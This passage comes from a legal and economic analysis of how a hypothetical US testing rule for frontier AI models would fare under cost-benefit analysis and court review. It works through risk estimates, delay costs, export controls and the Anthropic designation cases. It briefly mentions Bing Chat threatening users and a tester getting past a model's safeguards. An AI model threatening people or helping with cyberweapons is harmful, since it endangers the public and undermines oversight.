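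The terrorism exercise is a precedent for estimating losses but not likelihood, because the government specified the bomb and asked for the losses, much as the Financial Stability Oversight Council assumed MetLife's distress. Underwriters estimating the likelihood of an AI catastrophe would be using their judgment, as Ord did, although critics could challenge each step of a detailed scenario. The total would be too low if nobody imagined the worst scenarios. It could also be too high, because a detailed story can sound convincing even though every added detail makes it less probable.

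An actual insurance premium would be better evidence, since an insurer that underestimates a risk loses money. If an insurer charged $5 million a year for a policy that paid $10 billion after a catastrophe, and expected to cover its costs, it must have put the annual chance at no more than 1 in 2,000. But policies typically exclude catastrophic risks, according to Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025). Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, thinks a specialized insurer for the major developers is unlikely to emerge unless the government requires those developers to buy cover. Critics of relying on insurers add that insurers sometimes underprice policies to win customers. A $10 billion policy would also cover less than a thousandth of a $13.7 trillion loss, so the premium could help estimate the probability of a catastrophe but would greatly understate the harm.

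### What past incidents can show

Records of AI incidents are most useful for small failures, and even those records are incomplete. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, complain that Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong. They think developers have little reason to disclose such failures, so requiring evidence before regulating can reward companies for withholding it.

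An agency could extrapolate from common small losses to rare large ones, but the estimate would be very sensitive to how quickly incidents become rarer as their cost rises. Suppose AI incidents that cost at least $1 million happen 100 times a year. If they become ten times rarer with each tenfold increase in cost, the yearly chance of an event costing at least $13.7 trillion is 1 in 137,000. If they become only 5.6 times rarer, the chance is about 1 in 2,250. Several years of records on small incidents might not show which pattern is right, or whether either holds for losses that large.

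### Two published calculations

Shulman and Thornley set out to show that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more spending on preventing catastrophes, even if future generations count for nothing. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and consider a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. Their cautious calculation has four steps:

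1. The package costs $400 billion and lowers the chance of a global catastrophe in the next decade by 0.1 percentage points.
2. At least five-ninths of Americans would die in such a catastrophe, so the package saves an average of 181,500 American lives.
3. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the Transportation Department's range for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the whole cost comes first and the whole benefit ten years later, discounting at 7 percent leaves $646 billion.

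The value of a life and the discount rate are deliberately unfavourable to the package. Under assumptions the analysts consider more realistic ($11.8 million a life, a 3 percent discount rate and a reduction of 0.5 percentage points), the benefits are about 20 times the costs.

The weak point is the assumed risk reduction of 0.1 percentage points. They estimate the total risk at about 1.85 percent over the decade, so the package has to remove around a twentieth of it. To support this assumption, they claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of the possible worlds that fit the available evidence. That explains what the assumption means but offers little evidence for it. If the true reduction were 0.05 percentage points, the benefits on their cautious figures would be $323 billion, and the package would fail the cost-benefit test.

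An agency also could not use their result for an AI rule. Most of the spending they itemize goes to preventing pandemics. Only about $10 billion is for AI, and it pays for research and governance work, not for companies to comply with a rule. But the agency could use their method, since the hypothetical rule would also cost $10 billion over a decade. On their cautious assumptions, the rule would break even if it lowered the decade's risk of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000, which is 0.15 percent of the AI risk implied by Ord's estimate. If the rule led to $30 billion a year in forgone gains, it would have to remove 4.6 percent of that risk to break even.

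Jones, an economist, compares AI risk with Covid-19. Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a disease that killed about 0.3 percent of the population, though Jones accepts that this may not have been the right amount. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. In Jones's baseline model, AI has a 1 percent chance of causing extinction after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Jones concludes that society should spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade. Across 10 million simulations with other assumptions, the average is 8.1 percent, although the best amount is zero in a third of them.

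These shares look too high even on Jones's own assumptions. With GDP of $85,000 per person, spending 15.8 percent a year for ten years costs about $134,000 per person. In the model, that spending lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent, which is worth $33,000 per person at $10 million a life. This is probably because Jones measures spending in ten-year periods but the value of a life in single years of consumption. If both were in the same units, the first dollar of spending in the baseline would bring only about 40 cents in benefits, and optimal spending in the model would be zero.

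An agency should therefore not cite the 8 percent figure. The correction does not weaken the case for every AI rule, because the baseline assumes that safety spending is very ineffective. A rule aimed at the most dangerous models could be far more effective per dollar, but the agency would have to demonstrate this.

### The gains that a delay would forgo

A testing rule may cost the public much more than it costs developers. Suppose each year's new models add $120 billion to the yearly value Americans get from AI. If the rule delays every release by three months, people are always three months behind and lose $30 billion a year, or roughly 0.1 percent of GDP. A one-week delay would cost $2.3 billion a year, more than twice the compliance cost. The table applies these delays to the million-death event, assuming the rule removes 10 percent of the danger.

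| Yearly chance without the rule | Benefit | Net benefit, no delay | Net benefit, one-week delay | Net benefit, three-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $14 million | −$1.0 billion | −$3.3 billion | −$31 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | $1.4 billion | +$0.4 billion | −$1.9 billion | −$29.6 billion |
| 1 in 100 | $13.7 billion | +$12.7 billion | +$10.4 billion | −$17.3 billion |

With a three-month delay, the rule fails the cost-benefit test even if the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 100 a year. If developers can run the tests while they prepare a release, it passes at 1 in 1,000. The length of the delay may therefore decide the result, and an agency can estimate and control the delay much more easily than the danger. For example, the agency could limit testing to models that are clearly more capable than earlier ones, or set a deadline after which a developer may release the model.

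The forgone gains can include lives. At $13.7 million per life, $30 billion a year is equivalent to about 2,200 lives a year, so a delay to new medicines that caused that many deaths would be enough to produce the last column. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asked what one-time risk of extinction people should accept in exchange for 10 percent annual economic growth. He found that fairly large risks were worth taking if AI also helped people live longer.

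Opponents of regulation base their case on such gains. In *The Folly of AI Regulation*, Yun (2024) argues that a rule can succeed against a specific harm and still leave society worse off by slowing innovation. In *The Folly of Regulating against AI's Existential Threat* (2022), the law professor John McGinnis argues that regulation would sacrifice progress for little safety, because regulators cannot tell which lines of research are dangerous and the risks are neither imminent nor probable. He adds that national rules might let hostile countries get ahead, and that no treaty could solve this because nobody can verify what research another country is doing. He would subsidize safe AI instead.

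McGinnis's argument is strongest against restrictions on research. The hypothetical rule applies to finished models, which testers can examine, so the agency would not have to guess which research will prove dangerous. His view that the risks were not imminent needs revisiting after four years of rapid progress. His argument about foreign competitors still applies, because a delay at home gives them time to catch up and the rule does nothing about their models. An agency should count the resulting harm as a cost if it can explain how that harm would occur.

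Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, make the opposite case. They rely on the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious and irreversible harm. They argue that international law already obliges governments to act on the possibility that AI could cause human extinction. Their argument is a good answer to anyone who wants proof of the danger before any regulation, but an agency cannot use it to decide whether to spend $1 billion or $31 billion. An agency that ignored the $31 billion figure could accept almost any cost. Broughel, in *Rules for Robots*, cautions AI regulators against "Pascal's mugging", another name for the fanaticism problem that arose in the collider calculations.

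The forecast of gains is also uncertain. An agency that counted $120 billion a year in expected progress but refused to count an uncertain catastrophe would be treating similar evidence differently, as NHTSA did with carbon. The agency should also consider that a serious accident could slow AI progress. Trout warns that the AI equivalent of the Three Mile Island reactor accident would damage the whole industry's reputation. If the resulting restrictions would cost Americans $1 trillion in lost progress, lowering the yearly chance of such an accident by 1 percentage point would be worth $10 billion.

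### Cheaper alternatives

The White House order requires the agency to compare its rule with reasonable alternatives. The agency could pay for safety research, as McGinnis suggests, although developers would not have to use the results. It could also license private organizations to verify that models meet safety goals set by the government, a proposal that Truth on the Market discusses. Competition among verifiers might shorten delays, but it might also reward the most lenient verifiers.

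A rule that required only reporting would cost very little. Casper and colleagues think regulators should start with measures that help people find and study the risks. Reporting that cost $1 million a year would be worthwhile if it had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of preventing a pointless $1 billion rule. It could also show that a stricter rule was urgent.

Reporting does not stop an attack, however, so the risk remains while the agency waits for the results. If the million-death event has a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance and the full rule would cut that chance by a tenth, each year of waiting adds $1.4 billion in expected losses and saves $1 billion in compliance costs. In that case the agency should adopt the full rule now if the tests would not delay releases, but waiting is much better if they would delay every release by three months.

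## How a court would review the AI rule

A developer that objected to the $1 billion testing and security rule could sue under the Administrative Procedure Act and ask a court to examine the agency's reasons. In 2026, however, the federal government controlled AI models mostly by means other than rules, and a developer that objected to these other measures might never get a hearing on their costs and benefits.

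### AI controls outside this kind of review

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. A letter from the department required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, could use its Mythos 5 or Fable 5 models. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the department can impose such a requirement immediately, without public notice or comment.

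The department would have struggled to defend the letter under arbitrary-and-capricious review. It relied partly on a regulation about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but restricted foreigners everywhere. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, it did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The government also reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. But Congress has exempted export controls from this kind of review. With two exceptions, the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on rulemaking and judicial review do not apply to the department's functions under the export-control statute (50 U.S.C. § 4821). The National Academies describe a similar exemption in the 1979 law on exports.

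A company can still argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued in June. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that the company claims the order went beyond the export-control statute. The claim is strong. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, from 2009 to 2014, that remote access to cloud software is not an export. Someone who sends a prompt to Fable never sees its weights, the numbers that make up the model. The department could reply that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities by training on its answers. But the department's regulations do not treat giving compiled software to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes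 reconstruct the source code from it.

Legion might have trouble getting a court to reach that question. When ordinary review is unavailable, a challenger can still claim that an agency exceeded its powers, but the Supreme Court compared that claim to a Hail Mary pass in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025). Legion could answer that the exemption covers only functions under the statute, so it cannot protect an order the statute never authorized. The government could also argue that the case is moot because both models returned on July 1. If the case continued, the government could show the judge classified evidence privately under BIS's *§ 756.3 Judicial review of agency action*. None of these arguments would require the department to compare costs with benefits.

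The government's testing framework is even harder to challenge. An executive order of June 2, 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" for reviewing frontier models. Just Security notes that the order creates no licensing requirement, and argues that courts would quickly block one that lacked a plausible basis in statute. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but kept it secret. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that it is unclear which models the framework covers. The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the framework is voluntary in name only.

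Courts normally review only final agency action, which means a completed decision with legal consequences. A developer that agrees to testing has no such decision to challenge. The developer could argue that nobody can safely refuse when the government might respond with an export-control letter, but a court would probably want to see an actual refusal and penalty.

When a state legislature passes an AI law, no agency has to justify it, so *State Farm* does not apply. A federal court instead asks whether the law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. For most economic legislation, any conceivable rational basis is enough, much as under the 1935 test that Pierce hopes will not return. Under one doctrine, courts do compare costs and benefits, and can strike down a state law if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive in relation to its local benefits. But in *National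 Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's restrictions on pork, and several justices doubted that judges could make such comparisons at all. In December 2025 Trump issued an order intended to preempt or penalize burdensome state AI regulation, but the order cannot cancel a state statute by itself. The law firm DWT (2025) expects states to challenge any concrete steps to carry it out.

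Livermore notes that people who want a federal AI rule can also petition an agency for one and challenge a refusal in court, as happened with greenhouse gases in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007). The court would defer heavily to the agency, and the petitioners would first need a statute authorizing the agency to act.

### A forecast from 2024

Shortly before *Loper Bright*, a 2024 forecast predicted that courts would rarely stop a frontier AI rule because of its cost-benefit analysis. Courts were overturning about 30 percent of challenged regulations, but two administrative lawyers thought that few challenges involved the substance of the analysis. If an agency met the basic standards and gave reasons for its controversial choices, courts would usually defer.

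Since that forecast, *Seven County* has favoured agencies, while *Loper Bright* and the D.C. Circuit's 2024 decision on pipeline repairs have favoured challengers. The forecast still looks right for a careful agency whose statute only requires it to consider costs, but too optimistic if the statute requires benefits to justify costs.

The larger change is outside the courts. An AI rule must now satisfy the ten-for-one requirement as well as White House review. The government has also found that it can restrict a model by letter. Cost-benefit analysis may therefore stop an AI rule before a judge sees it, without limiting the controls the government actually uses.

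### Does the statute allow the rule?

Suppose the agency nevertheless issues its rule after public comment, and a developer sues. To win, the agency has to survive every objection. If it had a 90 percent chance of surviving each of five independent objections, it would survive all five only 59 percent of the time. Real objections overlap, so this figure is only a rough guide.

The developer would first challenge the agency's authority. No current statute plainly lets an agency require tests before a company releases a frontier model. If the agency relied on an older, general law, the developer would invoke the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a matter of vast economic and political importance. The Supreme Court struck down Trump's emergency tariffs in February 2026, but in *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine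 After Learning Resources*, Del Terzo (2026) writes that the doctrine's future is far from settled. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, thinks the Court's recent rulings leave only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models, which anyone can download.

The agency could reply that its rule imposes only $1 billion in compliance costs. The developer would respond that delayed releases could also cost Americans $30 billion a year, and would quote the agency's own warnings about catastrophe to show how important the question is. Under an old general statute, the developer would probably win. A new law that named frontier models and directed the agency to set testing and security requirements would remove most of this objection.

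Such a law would also determine how the agency could justify the rule. Congress might bar the agency from considering cost, as in *Whitman*, tell it to regulate where "appropriate", as in *Michigan*, or require benefits to justify costs, as it did for pipelines. It might also set a minimum level of risk. In *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), four justices read a workplace safety law to require a "significant" risk before the government could tighten its limit on benzene, a chemical that causes leukaemia. They suggested that a 1 in 1,000 chance of death could be significant and a 1 in a billion chance could not, but left the agency to draw the line between them.

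Those odds applied to one exposed person, which makes them hard to apply to a catastrophe. If an event that would kill a million Americans has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year, a given American's risk of dying from it is 1 in 340,000 a year, or about 1 in 4,250 over an 80-year life. The developer would cite the individual risk, and the agency would cite the expected toll of 1,000 deaths a year. Congress could prevent this dispute by specifying which measure it meant.

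Even a clear statute would not settle a free speech claim against the rule. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) finds it unclear whether model weights are speech but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system. A rule that blocked publication of weights would be more vulnerable to such a claim than one that required a company to protect its weights from theft.

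### Is there evidence for the probability?

The developer would next point out that no AI model has caused a catastrophe on this scale and that researchers' estimates change with survey wording. It would quote Judge Smith's view that concern about an uncertain event should depend on both its probability and its magnitude. The agency would cite *Baltimore Gas* on deference at the frontiers of science. Its case would be much stronger if it had also asked the public for evidence, answered the models that commenters submitted, and tested what current AI systems can do.

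Two courts have recently disagreed about how far to trust a government claim of AI risk. In early 2026 the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The department acted under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts.

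Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found one designation arbitrary and capricious in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The department had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. It claimed that Anthropic might sabotage its own software, but Lin found no articulable basis for that fear. An official had first warned that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during a military operation, but a week later discussed only the danger of tampered updates.

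In September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation over a dissent. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Judge Katsas wrote that balancing the risks of new technology was part of the Secretary's responsibility. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that he had worried at the hearing that the model was "still unpredictable". Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October.

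An agency defending a safety rule could quote the D.C. Circuit on unpredictable technology, but it should not expect the same deference. That case concerned what the military buys, and in April the court had cited an active military conflict when it refused to suspend the designation. Lin's main objection, that nothing about Anthropic's technology set it apart, would not apply to a rule that covered every frontier developer. The agency would still need the articulable basis she demanded, and published test results should largely provide it.

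Scholars disagree about how much more a court should ask for. Jacob Gersen and Adrian Vermeule, in *Thin Rationality Review* (2016), argue that an agency needs reasons for its choice but does not have to find the best choice or gather all the evidence it could. Gathering evidence takes time and money, so an agency can reasonably decide to stop. On this view, a court should accept the AI rule if the agency had read the evidence and could explain why it thought the danger was serious enough to justify the rule.

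Vermeule goes further in *Rationally Arbitrary Decisions in Administrative Law* (2015), arguing that an agency must sometimes choose even though no available reason favours one option. The evidence on AI may not show whether a 1 in 1,000 chance is a better estimate than 1 in 3,000, yet declining to regulate is also a choice. A court that demands a reason for the exact number is asking for something nobody can supply. The argument is persuasive about the exact number, but it does not excuse an agency from gathering evidence that would narrow the range. It would also protect an agency that later repealed the rule by choosing the lower estimate.

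Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner (not Richard Posner, who put a dollar value on extinction) want courts to demand more quantification from agencies. In *Unquantified Benefits and the Problem of Regulation Under Uncertainty* (2016), they argue that agencies should use numbers even when the data are poor, because a rough estimate is better than none and later evidence can improve it. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Judicial Role* (2018), they argue that judges can enforce this. If the AI rule removes a tenth of the danger, and the million-death event is the only harm it prevents, the rule breaks even when the yearly chance of that event is 1 in 1,370. An agency that adopts the rule on that basis is already assuming at least that much risk, and a practical advantage of publishing the assumption is that others can test it.

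Cass Sunstein, who headed OIRA under Obama, takes a position between these. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Arbitrariness Review* (2017), he argues that an agency may be acting arbitrarily if it fails to quantify costs and benefits, or to show that the benefits justify the costs, unless it can explain why. Being unable to quantify them can be a sufficient explanation. He has suggested that even a $600 million rule against financial crises could survive review without a figure for its benefits.

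The decisions so far fit Sunstein's position best. The CFTC won without a number because it explained why nobody could supply one, and the SEC lost its buyback case because it ignored suggested methods for producing one. If the agency published a range, showed where each figure came from and admitted what it could not estimate, its rule would probably survive this objection under a statute that required it only to consider costs. Under a pipeline-style statute, the result would be much less certain.

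### Would the rule itself make a difference?

The developer may have a stronger case if it accepts that AI could cause a catastrophe but denies that this rule would prevent one. It could point out that attackers could use foreign models, that safeguards can fail, and that companies already test their models voluntarily. The secret federal framework would strengthen this last point, because the rule would not add tests that developers already undergo.

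The earlier estimate that the rule removes 10 percent of the danger assumed that developers would stop half of the preventable attacks without it. If they would stop nine-tenths, the rule removes only 2 percent, and the break-even chance of the million-death event rises from 1 in 1,370 a year to 1 in 274.

The dispute over Fable shows how technical this question can become. The government said a tester had bypassed the model's safeguards and could have used it to build a cyberweapon. Anthropic replied that the test had revealed only minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find. If Anthropic was right, withdrawing Fable prevented very little harm, however dangerous cyberattacks are in general. An agency could test such a claim by comparing how covered and uncovered models perform on the same tasks.

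An agency that had run these comparisons would probably win, because courts defer to reasonable predictions based on tests. An agency that listed dangerous abilities and assumed its requirements would work would probably lose, as PHMSA did when it could not show its valves would close in time. The agency has more control over the evidence that its requirements would work than over the probability of a catastrophe, so it should put much of its effort into that evidence.

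### Delay and cheaper alternatives

If the agency counted compliance costs but left out the losses from delay, the developer would have an excellent argument. In *Michigan*, the Court treated any disadvantage as a cost, and the losses from delay could be 30 times the compliance costs. The agency could reply that forecasts of AI's benefits are speculative, but its own forecast of catastrophe is speculative too. It would do better to estimate the delay, limit it and explain why the remaining loss is acceptable.

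Both sides could cite Sunstein's work on catastrophe. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) and later writing, he argues that regulators should pay special attention to catastrophic risks, and that when they cannot assign probabilities, they may sometimes choose the policy with the least bad worst case. But he also insists that they consider what the precaution costs and what new dangers it creates. His argument therefore supports a $1 billion rule much better than a $31 billion one. Under his approach, the agency would also have to consider whether delaying AI would leave people exposed to other disasters.

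The developer would also propose a cheaper rule that covers only the three most capable developers. If the million-death event has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, covering all ten developers produces $1.37 billion in benefits. Covering only the top three would cost $300 million and might achieve 80 percent of those benefits.

| Coverage | Cost | Benefit | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
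| Three developers | $300 million | $1.1 billion | $800 million |
| All ten | $1 billion | $1.37 billion | $370 million |

The full rule passes the cost-benefit test, but its last $700 million in costs adds only about $270 million in benefits. The agency could still defend the full rule, for example by showing that the other seven developers would soon catch up or that attackers would switch to their models. It could not just assert that the narrower rule was inadequate. Lin rejected the department's statement that no "less intrusive measures" were reasonably available, because nothing in the record showed that officials had considered any. The statute in that case required them to consider such measures. Most statutes don't, but under *State Farm* an agency must at least consider an obvious alternative and respond to serious ones that commenters propose. Whether the agency wins should therefore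 depend on whether it analysed the narrower rule.

### Explaining the change of position

The government has often said that AI needs less regulation. Trump revoked the 2023 executive order on AI, and his administration rescinded a rule on exporting model weights, saying it "stifled American innovation". The developer would ask why the government now wanted mandatory tests. Under *FCC v. Fox Television Stations, Inc.* (2009), an agency that changes policy must acknowledge the change and give good reasons for it. It need not prove that the new policy is better than the old one, but it must explain more if it contradicts its earlier factual findings or upsets plans that companies based on the old policy.

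This is probably the easiest objection for an honest agency to answer, because AI models have become far more capable since those decisions. The agency would need to say so, cite the evidence and admit that it had previously relied on voluntary testing. If the evidence included results from the secret framework, the agency would also have to disclose enough for the public to comment on them.

Timing can undermine even a good explanation. In the Anthropic case, officials wrote their factual justification one business day after the Secretary had publicly ordered the designation, which Lin treated as a sign that the decision came before the reasons. By contrast, the Supreme Court accepted a six-week reconsideration in *Biden v. Texas* (2022). A normal rulemaking takes months, but if a president announced the outcome at the start, the developer could still argue that the decision came first.

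### Three ways to justify the rule

The agency has to choose its justification when it issues the rule, because its lawyers cannot substitute a better one in court. The agency might rely on a single expected-value figure based on extinction. If the yearly chance of extinction is 1 in 1,000 and the rule removes a tenth of that risk, the benefit is about $470 billion a year. If the chance is 1 in a million, the benefit is $470 million, less than half of the rule's $1 billion cost, and the agency has no test that could exclude the lower estimate. The higher figure would also justify a rule a hundred times as expensive, so the agency could not use it to explain why it stopped at $1 billion. A judge would have good reason to see such a figure as the "trump card" that Judge Smith rejected in the asbestos case.

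The table shows a break-even analysis with moderate scenarios. It gives one combination of risks at which the rule's benefits would cover its compliance cost, assuming the rule reduces each risk by a tenth.

| American deaths | Yearly chance without the rule | Benefit of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 50 | $274 million |
| 100,000 | 1 in 500 | $274 million |
| 1 million | 1 in 3,000 | $457 million |

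The agency would then have to explain, with evidence for each scenario, why the real risks were probably at least this high. If the court rejected the largest scenario, the other two would need to be about 1.8 times as likely for the rule to break even. An agency with good evidence on the smaller attacks could survive that serious setback, but one whose only figure was for extinction would have no estimate left to support the rule.

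The agency could also make a qualitative case without estimating a probability. It would describe how an attack could happen, report what models did in tests, and explain why nobody could estimate the chance of success. This would avoid false precision, and Phillips-Robins would want such an explanation beside any figure that depends on a tiny probability. But the agency would find it hard to explain why the danger justified $1 billion, or why it would not also justify $31 billion.

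The best choice depends on the statute.

| What the statute says about cost | Extinction figure | Break-even analysis | Qualitative case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency may not consider it | Unlawful basis if weighed against cost | Unlawful basis | Best choice, if the danger meets the statute's test |
| Agency must consider it | Most exposed | Best choice | Reasonable chance if the agency shows why it has no estimate |
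| Benefits must justify it | Likely to fail | Best choice, but needs strong evidence | Most exposed |

The qualitative case is most vulnerable under a statute that requires benefits to justify costs, because the agency, like PHMSA in the valve case, would not have made the required comparison. Where the statute requires the agency only to consider cost, the extinction figure is the weakest justification, because an agency that chooses to rely on a number has to defend it. Where the statute bars the agency from considering cost, the agency can still prepare a break-even analysis for the White House, but it should not cite that analysis as a reason for the rule.

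### Remedy

If the developer wins on any point, the court can vacate the rule or return it to the agency while leaving it in force. Judges consider how serious the agency's errors are and how much disruption vacatur would cause. Lin cited a case in which the Ninth Circuit left an EPA decision in place because vacatur would have been "economically disastrous" and could have caused blackouts. The D.C. Circuit has also left designations in place where it found only procedural errors. Lin vacated Anthropic's designation because the errors were also substantive and because the government had shown no harm from more than five months without it.

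The agency would argue that a catastrophe might happen while its rule was suspended. But if the court has just held that the record does not support the agency's estimate of that risk, the agency can hardly use the estimate to keep the rule in effect. The argument is much stronger if the court accepted the danger and found fault only with the discussion of alternatives. The developer would reply that it could not recover its compliance costs from the government, and that the public would permanently lose the benefits it would have had from models during the delay.

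A court could also vacate only part of the rule. Protecting a model against theft does not depend on testing it for dangerous abilities and need not delay its release. If the agency justified the security and testing requirements separately and said it would have adopted either one alone, the security requirement might stand even if the court vacated the testing requirement.

A victory for one developer might not protect the others. Courts that find a rule unlawful have usually vacated it for everyone, but in *Trump v. CASA, Inc.* (2025), which limited nationwide injunctions, the Supreme Court left open whether the Administrative Procedure Act permits this. If relief reached only the developer that sued, its nine competitors would still have to comply until they brought their own cases.

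If the court vacated the rule, the agency could reissue it with better reasons, as the NRC did with its study of spent fuel. It would first have to repeat public comment and White House review, and find savings elsewhere to offset the rule's cost. If the presidency had changed hands in the meantime, the new administration could decline to reissue the rule.
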